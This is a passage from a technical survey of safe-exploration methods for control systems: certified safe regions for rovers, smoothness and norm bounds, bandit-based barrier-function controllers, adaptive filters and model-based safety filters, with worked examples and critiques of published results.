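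The second test used satellite data from a 40 × 40 patch of Mars near a crater. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the patch. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computation with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. After exploration, the average reward was 0.981 for CoLSafe-MDP and 0.567 for SNO-MDP.

It is unclear how much more ground Murali and colleagues' algorithm certified than SNO-MDP did. They report 1,979 certified safe states, against 674 for SNO-MDP, but the patch has only 1,600 cells, about 1,330 of them safe, so 1,979 can't be a count of different safe cells.

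They also kept the slope bound of 0.08 from the random grid. On Mars, the bound means a cell next to a 25-degree slope can't be steeper than 29 degrees. Measurements on gentle ground can't show whether the bound also holds at a crater's rim.

### What the guarantees promise

If its assumptions hold, CoLSafe-MDP keeps the rover out of unsafe cells throughout its operation with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is 95 per cent in these experiments. Exploration also ends after a limited number of moves, but the limit is very loose. It is about 1.5 million moves on the 400-cell grid if the intervals must narrow to a $\beta$ of 0.1 and no trip takes more than 38 moves. Exploration is much faster in practice because each measurement also improves the estimates for nearby cells.

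In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for a system whose response to commands is not fully known, such as a racing car whose tyre grip in a fast corner may be uncertain. The system must also learn in one continuous run, without being reset to the start.

Their method keeps every model of the system that fits the data so far. It carries out a plan only if they all predict that the system will stay within its limits and end in a known safe set. At least one model must also predict that the plan will lead somewhere uncertain. The system then either gets there and collects new data, or ends up somewhere else, which shows that that model was wrong.

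At each stage $n$, the plans form three nested sets:

$$\Pi^{p}_n \subseteq \Pi^{\star}_n \subseteq \Pi^{o}_n$$

The plans in $\Pi^{p}_n$ are safe under every remaining model, those in $\Pi^{\star}_n$ are truly safe, and those in $\Pi^{o}_n$ are safe under at least one remaining model. The theorem on maximum safe dynamics exploration states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never breaks its limits and exploration ends in finite time. By then, the system can certify every truly safe plan that keeps a small margin from the limits and is connected to the plans it could already certify. It may first have to move to the right starting point within the safe set.

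This theorem limits conservatism as well as accidents, so a filter that prevented all accidents by blocking everything would not satisfy it. The proofs in the hovering-craft section assumed a perfect filter, whereas this one shows how a cautious estimate can become nearly right without a failure.

The theorem applies only if the system can stay in the safe seed indefinitely and move between any two states in it, the engineers know a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can vary, and the noise is bounded. Noise limits how far the safe region can grow. If the engineers can only ever know the braking car's spare distance to within half a metre, they can't certify any speed above 19.8 m/s, where the spare distance falls to half a metre.

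Finally, the system must not change during the tests. SafeOpt and CoLSafe-MDP narrow their intervals but never widen them, so they never withdraw a certification. If the worn tyres from the earlier example lowered the true limit to 18 m/s after the third test, the certified limit would still be 19.93 m/s.

### Safe regions that exploration can't reach

The theorem covers only plans connected to the ones the system can already certify. Suppose a motor runs safely below 1,000 revolutions per minute and above 1,500, but shakes itself apart in between. Engineers who start at 800 and measure the vibration can raise the certified speed almost to 1,000, where the safety margin runs out. They can't certify 1,600, because their measurements would also fit a motor that fails at every speed above 1,000.

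Sui and colleagues define the region that an algorithm can reach from the seed by repeatedly applying the smoothness rule, and point out that no algorithm with the same measurement accuracy can establish that anything outside it is safe. To certify the higher speeds, the engineers need something more, such as a second safe seed, a physical model of the vibration, or permission to risk a motor in a test.

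Ground that is safe by only a small margin can also separate two regions. With the settings in the rover experiment, a cell's average must be about 0.16 above the threshold before its measurements can certify the next cell as safe. Half of that margin allows for uncertainty in the average, and the other half for a possible drop between cells. A wide strip of ground that is only just safe would therefore keep the rover from better ground beyond it, however many measurements it took.

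### When the smoothness bound is wrong

An engineer can usually check a safe seed from experience, but the smoothness bound also has to hold in places nobody has tested. For the braking car, the spare distance shrinks by 2.5 metres per m/s at a speed of 20 m/s, and more slowly below that, so any bound of at least 2.5 is safe. Suppose the engineers estimate the bound from approaches at up to 15 m/s. The steepest slope in their data is 1.875, so they round it up to 2. Their first test certifies 20.5 m/s, and the car hits the barrier at about 4 m/s. Their bound agreed with all their data, but the spare distance shrinks faster at speeds they had not tried.

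A bound that is too high only slows exploration. With a bound of 6.25, the limit takes nine tests to pass 19.93 m/s, instead of three. The tests are still worth doing, because a car with brakes half as strong would also meet this bound, and engineers who calculated a safe speed for that car would set the limit at only 14 m/s. Measuring the spare distance lets them get close to 20 m/s without knowing how strong the brakes are.

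Methods based on Gaussian processes usually need a less intuitive number, an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Roughly, this norm is larger for functions that vary more or bend more sharply. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that SafeOpt's guarantees depend on this bound, and that there is no known practically relevant example of engineers deriving it from realistic prior knowledge. The paper proposes an alternative, LoSBO, whose safety depends only on a slope bound and a limit on the noise. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers can obtain the slope bound from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and can then adjust how the algorithm explores without affecting its safety.

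Another approach is to estimate the norm from data. A function fitted to the data tends to have a smaller norm than the true function, much as the slopes measured below 15 m/s were smaller than the slope at 20. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm separately for different parts of the function, so that one steep region does not make the algorithm too cautious elsewhere. A later paper, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. It also notes that slope and noise bounds are often unknown, and that a slope bound is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

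### When moves go wrong at random

CoLSafe-MDP assumes that the rover always ends up exactly where it is told to go. On sand or ice, the rover might skid off certified ground. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots whose moves have random results with known probabilities.

Their method starts from a set $S$ of fully certified states and a larger set $I$ of states that are safe to stand in. An action $a$ in state $x$ counts as a step back towards $S$ only if

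$$P\big(T(x,a) \in S\big) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(T(x,a) \in I\big) = 1$$

where $T(x,a)$ is the random state that follows. The action must have some chance of returning the robot to $S$ and no chance of taking it outside $I$. The method applies this test repeatedly to build longer ways back, and removes states from which a skid could leave the robot without one. When the robot approaches a new state, every place where it might land must have passed the same test.

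In the first experiments, a simulated robot had to cross eight areas with hazards such as craters. Each move went in the intended direction 35 per cent of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. Shinde and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that ignores slips when it certifies states. They then repeated the comparison on continuous ground, where they had to drop the guarantee that the robot can always return.

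| Ground | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Ignores slips | 35% | 65% |
| Grid | Allows for slips | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous | Ignores slips | 42% | 50% |
| Continuous | Allows for slips | 70% | 7% |
| Continuous | Allows for slips, with decreasing caution | 88% | 10% |

They attribute the remaining violations and failed attempts on continuous ground mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. These settings include the assumed rate at which safety changes with distance, so this is again the problem of the wrong smoothness bound.

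In the last row of the table, the method narrowed its confidence intervals by 1 per cent whenever the robot ran out of places to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations on each side. This made the method less cautious, because the safe region grew without a new measurement to support it. At the minimum width, a state at the edge of the certified region would have about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian process had the right settings. More robots reached the goal, but more also broke the safety limit.

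Random disturbances also make it harder to state what a guarantee covers. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) run the same control several times to estimate the probability that the system is in a safe state. Their condition applies to each moment separately. If it allows a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe at each moment, the chance of at least one failure over ten moments could be as high as 50 per cent. Engineers who want a 95 per cent chance of staying safe for a whole run would need a much stricter condition at each moment.

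### Exploring only where the task benefits

Mapping the whole reachable safe region can waste time because, as with the hovering craft, an accurate boundary matters only where the task brings the system close to it. Prajapat and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, SageDynX, which explores only until it can find a nearly optimal plan for the task. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to a type of model that needs less computation.

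At each step, their controller calculates two costs. The pessimistic cost comes from a plan that stays within the limits under every model that still fits the data, plus a penalty for uncertainty. The optimistic cost comes from the best plan under the most favourable of these models. If the two costs are far apart, better knowledge might save money, so the controller explores within its pessimistic limits. Once the gap falls below a set threshold, it stops exploring and concentrates on the task. If prices or targets change later and the gap widens again, it resumes exploring.

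They tested the controller on a simulated district heating network, which pipes hot water from a central station to buildings. For one day, the controller chose the temperature at the station, while the temperature at the furthest building and the station's power had to stay within limits. Exploration ended at about 4 a.m., and the system never broke a limit.

| Controller | Cost for the day |
|---|---|
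| Constant temperature | €7,458.89 |
| Learns during operation | €7,207.62 |
| Knows the exact model from the start | €7,199.90 |

The learning controller achieved 97 per cent of the savings possible with perfect knowledge. But it started with most of the model and had to learn only the final layer of a small neural network. Learning would probably take longer in a real network of pipes and buildings that behaved differently from the model.

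When caution gets in the way of the task, Shinde and colleagues' robot relaxes its safety requirement once it has nothing left to explore, while the heating controller keeps its requirement and collects more measurements within it. The controller's approach is safer, but it works only if measurements inside the certified region can provide information about what lies beyond it. The task also guided the hovering craft's greedy exploration, but without this protection against crashes.

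Comparing the pessimistic and optimistic plans can also show engineers that a filter may be too cautious, which a record of safe operation can't do. If a new timetable called for 19 m/s, the braking car, with its certified limit of 15 m/s, would have a slow pessimistic plan and a fast optimistic one. The difference in their travel times would be the time the car could save if the higher speed turned out to be safe. The car could then begin the braking tests immediately, even though its filter still had plenty of safe speeds to choose from.

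## Controllers that learn when they come close to the boundary

A rover exploring from a safe seed always has known safe actions to return to, but engineers may not know any safe actions for a new machine whose response to commands is still uncertain. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for this situation that explores only when its filter can't find an acceptable action. It then has to learn enough to find one before the system leaves the safe set.

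Most of the earlier systems had to learn where the safe set ends. Here the engineers know the boundary and supply the barrier function $h$, but the controller has to learn the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state.

### A lower bound for safety and an upper bound for exploration

The controller fits a Gaussian process to measurements of how fast the state changes. After $N$ measurements, it uses this model to calculate the lowest and highest plausible rates at which $h$ would change if the system took action $u$ in state $x$:

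$$\text{LCB}_N(x,u) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,\mu_N(x,u) - L_h\,\beta_N\sqrt{\text{tr}\,\Sigma_N(x,u)}$$

$$\text{UCB}_N(x,u) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,\mu_N(x,u) + L_h\,\beta_N\sqrt{\text{tr}\,\Sigma_N(x,u)}$$

The model predicts that the state will change at the rate $\mu_N$, and multiplying this by the slope of $h$ gives the predicted rate of change of $h$. The other term is the uncertainty, where $\Sigma_N$ holds the model's variances, $\beta_N$ sets how wide the interval must be for the chosen level of confidence, and $L_h$ is the most $h$ can change per unit of change in the state.

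The filter accepts an action only if

$$\text{LCB}_N(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

and takes the acceptable action closest to the nominal policy's proposal. The function $\alpha$ limits how fast $h$ may fall, as in the earlier filters. The constant $\epsilon$ is a reserve. The engineers must know that in every state, at least one action beats the basic limit $-\alpha(h)$ by $\epsilon$ or more.

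When even the highest lower bound drops to the required level, the controller switches to the action with the highest upper bound. It applies it for a fixed sampling time $\Delta t$, measures how fast the state changes, updates the model and checks the filter again. The rule comes from bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and favour the one that might be best.

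Suppose a car at 20 m/s is following another at 18 m/s. The barrier function is the distance between them minus 1.8 seconds' worth of travel, and it currently stands at 2 metres. If $\alpha(h) = h$ and $\epsilon = 1$, an action needs a lower bound of at least −1.5 m/s. For simplicity, the car has only three options:

| Action | True rate of change of $h$ (m/s) | Bounds at first | Bounds after testing hard braking |
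|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | −2.0 | −4.0 to 0.0 | −4.0 to 0.0 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | −0.2 | −4.0 to 3.0 | −1.7 to 1.3 |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 3.4 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 3.0 to 3.8 |

No action is acceptable at first. The car tries hard braking because it has the highest upper bound. The measurement raises the lower bound for hard braking to 3.0, so the filter can now use it.

This choice also guarantees that each test is informative. The best available action reaches $-\alpha(h) + \epsilon$, so the tested action, which has the highest upper bound, has an upper bound at least that high. Its lower bound is at most $-\alpha(h) + \epsilon/2$, or the filter would have accepted it. The gap between its bounds is therefore at least $\epsilon/2$. With a Gaussian process, the gap can be this large at a tested action only a limited number of times, which Capone and colleagues call $\Delta N_{\max}$. After that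 many measurements, the filter has an acceptable action everywhere in the safe set.

Their theorem guarantees that if the system starts far enough inside the safe set and the sampling time is suitable, it stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also collects at most $\Delta N_{\max}$ measurements. The theorem requires a known limit on how fast the state can change and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics. Engineers find the same kind of norm bound hard to obtain for SafeOpt.

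### How often to measure

The theorem prints the condition on the sampling time as

$$\Delta t > \frac{\epsilon}{L_\alpha L_h L_{\dot{x}}\,\Delta N_{\max}}$$

where $L_\alpha$ is the steepest slope of $\alpha$ and $L_{\dot{x}}$ is the fastest the state can change. This asks for a long gap between measurements, although Capone and colleagues explain the theorem as requiring frequent ones. The last step of their proof needs the opposite inequality, with an extra factor of two:

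$$\Delta t < \frac{\epsilon}{2\,L_\alpha L_h L_{\dot{x}}\,\Delta N_{\max}}$$

The car example shows why the second version is right. Once $h$ is below 0.5 metres, the filter accepts only actions that keep $h$ from falling, so $h$ can drop from 0.5 metres to zero only while the car is exploring. If $h$ can fall by at most 10 m/s, this takes at least 0.05 seconds. To take 100 measurements in that time, the car must measure at least once every 0.5 milliseconds, as the corrected condition requires. The printed condition would allow one second between measurements, during which $h$ could fall by 10 metres.

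An earlier version of the work, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), also supports this reading. It sets the sampling time by dividing the shortest possible time to the boundary by the number of measurements needed.

A small reserve makes the condition much harder to meet. Halving $\epsilon$ at least quadruples the theorem's value for $\Delta N_{\max}$, so the sampling time must be at most one eighth as long.

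### Cruise control and a quadcopter

Capone and colleagues tested the controller in two simulations, in which it took a measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second during exploration. They chose this interval instead of calculating it from the theorem, because the number of measurements given by the theorem can be far larger than necessary.

In the first example, the goal was for a car to drive at 24 m/s while staying 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The controller had no model of the car, and it used its ten data points only to choose the Gaussian process's settings. Early in the run, the filter often had no acceptable action, so the car explored. After about six seconds it no longer needed to explore, and $h$ stayed above zero for all 100 seconds.

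The second simulation used a quadcopter that had to stay above the ground and within a fixed distance of a point. The controller had a model of how position depends on velocity but not of how the quadcopter would respond to its commands. It had a barrier function for each limit and alternated between them when exploring. It found acceptable actions after about two seconds, and the quadcopter then hovered in place for the rest of the 50-second simulation.

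They also ran 100 simulations of each system from different starting points, comparing their exploration rule with random commands. When measurements were infrequent, the systems sometimes left the safe set under both methods, which is further evidence that the sampling time must be short. Their rule failed less often than random commands and needed less data.

Unlike a simulation, a real car can't pause while the model updates. At this sampling rate, one second of exploration produces 100,000 measurements, far more than a standard Gaussian process can handle in real time. A real controller would need a faster model or a much longer sampling time, though the theorem might not cover the longer sampling time.

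### Caution that remains after exploration

The algorithm adds data to its model only while exploring. Once the filter has an acceptable action, the controller stops learning, even if the filter still blocks many safe actions.

In the three-action example, braking at 1 m/s² is safe. But its lower bound after the test is −1.7, slightly below the required −1.5, so the filter makes the car brake at 3 m/s² instead. Because the filter now has an action it can use in this state, nothing prompts the controller to collect more data on gentle braking.

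A short test would correct this. If the car coasted for a hundredth of a second, $h$ would fall by at most 4 centimetres out of 2 metres, even at the lowest plausible rate. In this model, a command's effect is proportional to its size, so the effect of gentle braking lies a third of the way from that of coasting to that of hard braking. If the test narrowed the bounds for coasting to between −2.4 and −1.6, the bounds for gentle braking would narrow to between −0.6 and 0.2. The filter would then accept gentle braking, even though the car had never tried it.

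Capone and colleagues note that their simulated car never reached the boundary because it stopped exploring too soon, and they leave closer approaches to future work. In the 2025 version, they suggest collecting more data whenever performance is poor, or exploring before the filter runs out of actions. Prajapat and colleagues include performance in the problem from the start. In their example, a drone flying among obstacles starts with cautious plans, and its flight approaches the optimum as it learns.

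More data about the dynamics would not correct $h$ itself. If the engineers chose the 1.8-second gap because a nervous test driver took over at anything shorter, but 1.2 seconds would be enough, the car would keep 1.8 seconds even with a perfect model of its brakes.

The engineers also can't choose $h$ without knowing something about the dynamics. Suppose the car is exactly at the limit and the vehicle ahead is 10 m/s slower. With a reserve of 1 m/s, the car must be able to brake at 6.1 m/s² or harder. If it can brake at only 5 m/s², it will follow too closely whatever it does, so exploration can't find an acceptable action.

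### Persistence of excitation

The test of coasting was useful because it differed from hard braking. Another test of hard braking would have given the controller more information about that action but little about the others. In general, a system's motion must keep varying enough for its data to identify every unknown parameter, a requirement control engineers call persistence of excitation.

Suppose the force resisting a car is $\theta_0 + \theta_1 v + \theta_2 v^2$ newtons at speed $v$, with true coefficients of 7, 6 and 5. At a steady 15 m/s, the resistance is 1,222 newtons. Coefficients of 0, 0 and 5.43 give the same force, so no amount of driving at that speed can show which set is right, and the car has to drive at other speeds to find out.

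Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, states the condition as

$$\int_t^{t+T_0} F(x(\tau))^{\top} F(x(\tau))\,d\tau \succeq \mu I \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

Here $F$ describes how each parameter affects the motion. In every period of length $T_0$, every combination of parameter errors must produce a measurable effect of strength at least $\mu$.

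In *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) describe a filter that learns a linear model while it runs and keeps the system a margin away from its limits. Part of the margin allows for random disturbances, and part allows for errors in the model. The part for model errors depends on how much data the filter has about the direction in which the system has moved least. If the system keeps moving enough in every direction, a condition called persistent excitation, four times as much data roughly halves this part, which shrinks toward zero over time. Without persistent excitation, the filter can remain too cautious however much data it collects.

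This work assumes persistent excitation, but the filter does nothing to produce it, and a filter can even reduce it. When a car follows at a steady distance or a quadcopter hovers in place, its motion varies too little to reveal much about its dynamics. The filter's success can therefore keep it cautious, even when it records every measurement and never mislabels one.

Random commands provide the necessary variety. In the 2023 version of their work, Capone and colleagues compared their rule with random commands and described this as a test against persistent excitation. Their rule was safer because it searched only for an action that would keep the system safe. A random sequence includes actions that don't help at that moment, but it would eventually reveal more about the effects of other actions.

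### Adapting faster near the boundary

Kamaldar's method, the composite adaptive control barrier function, applies to systems whose equations are known except for some constant parameters, such as the three resistance coefficients. The filter treats its current estimate $\hat\theta$ as correct, and the estimate changes continuously according to

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = \mathcal{P}\left[\Gamma\left(\kappa\,\phi^{\top} - \frac{\psi^{\top}}{h(1+h)} + \gamma F^{\top} e\right)\right]$$

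The first term helps the system reach its target, and $\phi$ describes how the parameters affect its progress. The last term is ordinary learning, which reduces the prediction error $e$, the difference between the measured and predicted motion. $\Gamma$, $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are chosen weights, and $\mathcal{P}$ keeps the estimate within a known range.

The middle term depends on the distance to the boundary through the factor $1/(h(1+h))$, which is about 0.009 at an $h$ of 10 and about 9 at an $h$ of 0.1. The vector $\psi$ describes how the parameters affect the rate of change of $h$, and the minus sign moves the estimate towards values that make the situation look more dangerous. When one car follows another, resistance helps the following car slow down, so this term lowers the estimated resistance.

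The estimate drifts by design, becoming more pessimistic when the car gets close to the boundary, whether or not any measurement suggests that resistance is low. This drift also keeps the system safe. Kamaldar adds up three quantities: a barrier term that becomes infinite at the boundary, a measure of distance from the target, and the error in the estimated parameters. He proves that under the adaptation rule this total can grow only at a limited rate, so it can't become infinite in finite time and the system can't reach the boundary. The proof holds even if $\gamma$ is zero, when the estimate ignores the prediction error entirely, so safety doesn't require the estimated parameters to converge to their true values.

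The proof assumes that the controller can apply as much force as it needs. Kamaldar limited the controls in the simulations, and the car reached those limits in the cruise-control test. The results below show that the method still worked in that test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will when the controls are limited.

| Task | Filter | Smallest $h$ | Average $h$ | Did the parameters converge? |
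|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Worst-case | 2.81 | 6.27 | Not estimated |
| Following a car | Adaptive | 0.17 | 0.53 | No |
| Passing an obstacle | Worst-case | 0.42 | 0.79 | Not estimated |
| Passing an obstacle | Adaptive | 0.04 | 0.52 | Yes, approximately |

The worst-case filter accounts for every parameter value within the known range. In the car test, both filters kept the required 1.8-second gap, but the adaptive filter left much less extra distance. Its estimates of the resistance coefficients never reached the true values, which Kamaldar attributes to the nearly constant speed.

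In the obstacle test, a robot had to reach a target despite an unknown drift. It learned the drift and arrived after 7.42 seconds, compared with 8.40 for the worst-case filter. In this test, $h$ is a difference between squared distances, so a value of 0.04 means that the robot passed about 4 millimetres from the obstacle. A real robot would need a larger margin.

Any path would have satisfied the condition, although Kamaldar credits the robot's curved path for the convergence. The drift adds directly to the robot's velocity, so even a robot trying to stand still could measure it. The same is true of the wind in a third test, where a drone had to fly through a gap 0.4 metres wide. The worst-case filter allowed for so much wind that the gap appeared closed, and the drone stopped in front of it. The adaptive filter learned the wind and let the drone through.

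The paper also states that with persistent excitation, the parameter error shrinks to zero. This seems too strong, because the middle term of the adaptation rule doesn't disappear when the estimate is correct. At the robot's target, for example, that term alone would hold the estimated drift about 0.04 m/s away from its true value of 0.3 m/s along that axis. This error is small and on the cautious side, but more data would not remove it.

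### When a wrong estimate is good enough

The worst-case filter used for comparison in the car test is unusually cautious because its range of parameters includes negative resistance, which would push the car forwards. An engineer who knew only that resistance slows a car could have set the estimate to zero and never updated it. The table shows how much distance each filter would keep beyond the 1.8-second gap when both cars drive at the same steady speed.

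| Speed (m/s) | Worst-case filter (m) | Resistance fixed at zero (m) | Correct resistance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 14 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 18 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 0 |

The 2.8-metre figure matches the smallest margin in Kamaldar's test. Fixing the resistance at zero would have removed about four fifths of the extra distance without any learning. The estimate errs on the safe side at every speed and uses at most about 2 metres of extra road, which most engineers would accept.

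An estimate's coefficients can also be wrong with little effect on the filter, as long as the total force is about right at the speeds the car drives. For example, the coefficients 0, 0 and 5.43 give exactly the right resistance at 15 m/s. At 18 m/s they overestimate it by about 25 newtons, which would make the car follow less than 3 centimetres too closely.

But conditions can change after the estimate is frozen. Suppose the car learned its resistance in a headwind that added 500 newtons, and the wind then dropped. A filter that kept the old estimate would overestimate the resistance slowing the car and let it follow about half a metre too closely. A heavier load or a downhill road could cause a similar error. Kamaldar's proof doesn't cover such changes either, because it assumes the parameters are constant.

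Even in constant conditions, engineers can't safely switch off the adaptation just because the system has stayed safe with wrong parameter estimates. Kamaldar's filter has no margin for errors in its estimate and relies on the estimate becoming more pessimistic as the system nears the boundary. If the engineers froze the estimate while it overstated the resistance, the car could cross a limit it had stayed within throughout the test. Before freezing it, they would need to add a margin for the remaining error or choose a value they know doesn't overstate the resistance.

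## Simulated robots whose filter is trained in a learned model

A controller that learns close to the boundary has to take a real system there. Near-failures are safer to get from a learned model, because engineers can let the simulated system crash as often as they like. But they have to fit the model to records from the real system, and if a filter was running when those records were made, they contain little data from near the boundary.

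*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains a filter inside a learned model to avoid both failure and any region where the model's predictions are uncertain. As real data accumulate, the uncertain region should shrink and the filter become less strict.

### Uncertainty as a second boundary

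The method starts with some data from the system and a rule that defines which states are failures. Seven neural networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, explain how to turn this disagreement into a measure of uncertainty. For a single state variable, the uncertainty that remains after combining the networks has variance

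$$v = \frac{n\,d}{n+d}$$

$n$ is the networks' estimate of the random noise in the system itself, and $d$ is the average squared difference between their predictions and the combined prediction. If $n$ is 4, $v$ is 0.8 when $d$ is 1 and 3 when $d$ is 12. If all seven networks make the same prediction, $v$ is zero. Dyna-SAuR treats a state-action pair as certain if the entropy of the prediction, which rises with $v$, is below a threshold. These pairs form the certain set.

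The filter then trains entirely in the model. It earns 1 for every simulated step that is both safe and certain. The first step that is either unsafe or uncertain ends the run and costs 100. With the discount of 0.99 that the researchers used, a run that ends after $T$ good steps is worth

$$G = 100\,(1 - 2 \times 0.99^{T})$$

This is −100 for a run that ends at once, about 0 after 69 steps and about 99 after 500. Because uncertainty carries the same penalty as a crash, the edge of the certain set acts as a second boundary, and the filter stops the system at whichever it reaches first.

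In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary, permits those on one side, and executes the permitted action closest to the one proposed. For a cart pushed by a force between −1 and 1, a filter output of 0.25 permits any force of −0.5 or more, and an output of 0.9 permits only forces of 0.8 or more. A small penalty on the size of the output discourages the filter from blocking more than necessary.

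Most of the simulated runs start from states that are useful for training the filter. For the cart, 30 per cent start from states 10 to 50 steps before an earlier simulated run failed or became uncertain. A deployed filter would prevent these near-failures, but simulating them takes only computing time. Another 65 per cent start from states in runs that earned high task rewards, where needless caution would do the most harm.

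Once the filter is ready, a control policy learns the task with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly during 40,000 steps on the actual system. The new records are added to the old ones, the networks train on all of them, and the next round begins with a new filter and a new policy.

### How the permitted region grows

Suppose seven networks are trained on approaches at up to 15 m/s to predict the braking car's spare distance. Their predictions will probably still agree up to perhaps 16 m/s, so the filter permits that speed. If the reward increases with speed, the car will soon drive at 16 m/s, and after the next refit the predictions may agree up to 17 m/s. Above 20 m/s the networks should all predict a crash, and that prediction then sets the limit.

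The car can therefore raise its limit without crashing, as it did in the braking tests with confidence bounds, where a known slope bound justified each increase. Here the size of each increase depends on how far past their data the networks happen to agree, and Frauenknecht and colleagues state that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee.

If the policy never proposes more than 14 m/s, the new records contain nothing faster, the networks get no new data to bring their predictions into agreement at 17 m/s, and the certain set stops growing. Dyna-SAuR does not reward the policy for visiting the edge of this set, and it subtracts from the policy's reward whenever the filter changes an action, which can teach the policy to stay well inside the limit. Random noise in the policy's actions counteracts this. Starting each round with an untrained policy probably does too, because that policy again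 proposes actions the filter has to change. But growth still depends mainly on whether the task leads the system towards the edge of the set.

### A cart and a walking robot

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In a version of CartPole, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal 4.1 units from the centre of a track that ended 4.8 units from the centre. Letting the pole lean more than about 24 degrees counted as a failure. In MuJoCo Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors had to walk while keeping its height and lean within limits. Staying within the height limit requires foresight, because a robot that has jumped too hard can't correct its height in the air.

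The experiments compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods over ten runs each. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty to keep the average number of failures low. DH-RL learns a similar filter by interacting with the system itself instead of a learned model. Infoprop-Dyna uses the same kind of learned model as Dyna-SAuR, but without any protection.

| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 30,000 steps | 4,000,000 steps |
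| Failures compared with the other methods | At least 100 times fewer | At least 100 times fewer |
| Task performance | Better than PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL | About equal to PPO-Lagrangian |
| Change over the rounds | Gradual improvement | Little improvement |

In CartPole, no run had more than one failure. Infoprop-Dyna earned more task reward on both systems, so the protection had a price.

The failure counts exclude any failures during initial data collection. The researchers collected these data with controllers that could already keep each system balanced, but added noise to the controllers' actions and replaced every second action with a random one. They imposed no safety limits, so failures could occur. The comparison is still fair because PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL had the same number of uncounted warm-up steps. But the Walker's initial dataset is as large as the data from 100 rounds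 of filtered training, and on a real robot this unprotected phase could cause most of the damage.

The initial data don't have to contain failures, because the researchers define failure as crossing a limit on position, height or angle. The networks only have to predict those quantities, whereas the safety critics described earlier had to learn from actual failures. The researchers also note that engineers could use logs from any other controller. The Walker needed so much data because the model has to be accurate for the whole range of combined motor commands that the filter allows.

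Training did not produce a reliable filter on either system when it used an earlier way of describing the cut, which allowed many equivalent descriptions of the same filter. Without the penalty on strictness, the CartPole filter still prevented failures, but the cart performed worse. CartPole failures increased when simulated runs started only from ordinary states, so practising on simulated near-failures prevented some actual failures, at least where the model was good.

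### Was the filter too cautious?

For CartPole, the researchers compared the predictions of five successive models with the true motion. Inside the certain set, every prediction they tested was within 0.01 of the true next state. The set grew from round to round, but the region where the model was accurate was always considerably larger. So the second boundary was also cautious, because it kept the cart out of places the model already predicted well.

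This test measures how cautious the certain set is, not how cautious the filter is. Task performance improved, which suggests that the filter also blocked fewer safe actions over time, but the researchers didn't count the safe actions it blocked. The test also covered only single steps in two slices of the state space, one with the pole upright and still and the other with the cart at rest in the centre. Neither slice includes a fast cart near the end of the track with a leaning pole, which is what makes this task dangerous.

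The Walker's certain set expanded less noticeably than the cart's. Eisele and colleagues say their method is limited in how well it expands the set in systems with many variables, and suggest that the robot could deliberately explore to improve its model.

A related filter called UPSi provides more evidence for the second boundary. It plans several steps ahead before each action and requires every step to be certain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone. This version broke the limits less often than an earlier filter that used several networks but had no certainty requirement. The two filters also calculate possible outcomes differently, so the requirement may not explain the whole improvement. The theory behind UPSi assumes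 that the model has negligible bias inside the certain set and that the set never shrinks.

### Computing trajectories that barely stay safe

Engineers who already have equations for a system's motion can calculate near-failures directly. Dallas and colleagues, whose boundary sampling came up in the first section, do this with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that an optimal trajectory must meet. If $h$ is zero on the edge of the permitted area, a smooth trajectory that only just stays inside must satisfy

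$$h(x_T) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla h(x_T) \cdot \dot{x}_T = 0$$

at the moment $T$ when it touches the edge. The first condition puts the system on the edge, and the second means that it is moving along the edge instead of across it. The method finds such points and then calculates backwards in time to see how the system could have arrived there.

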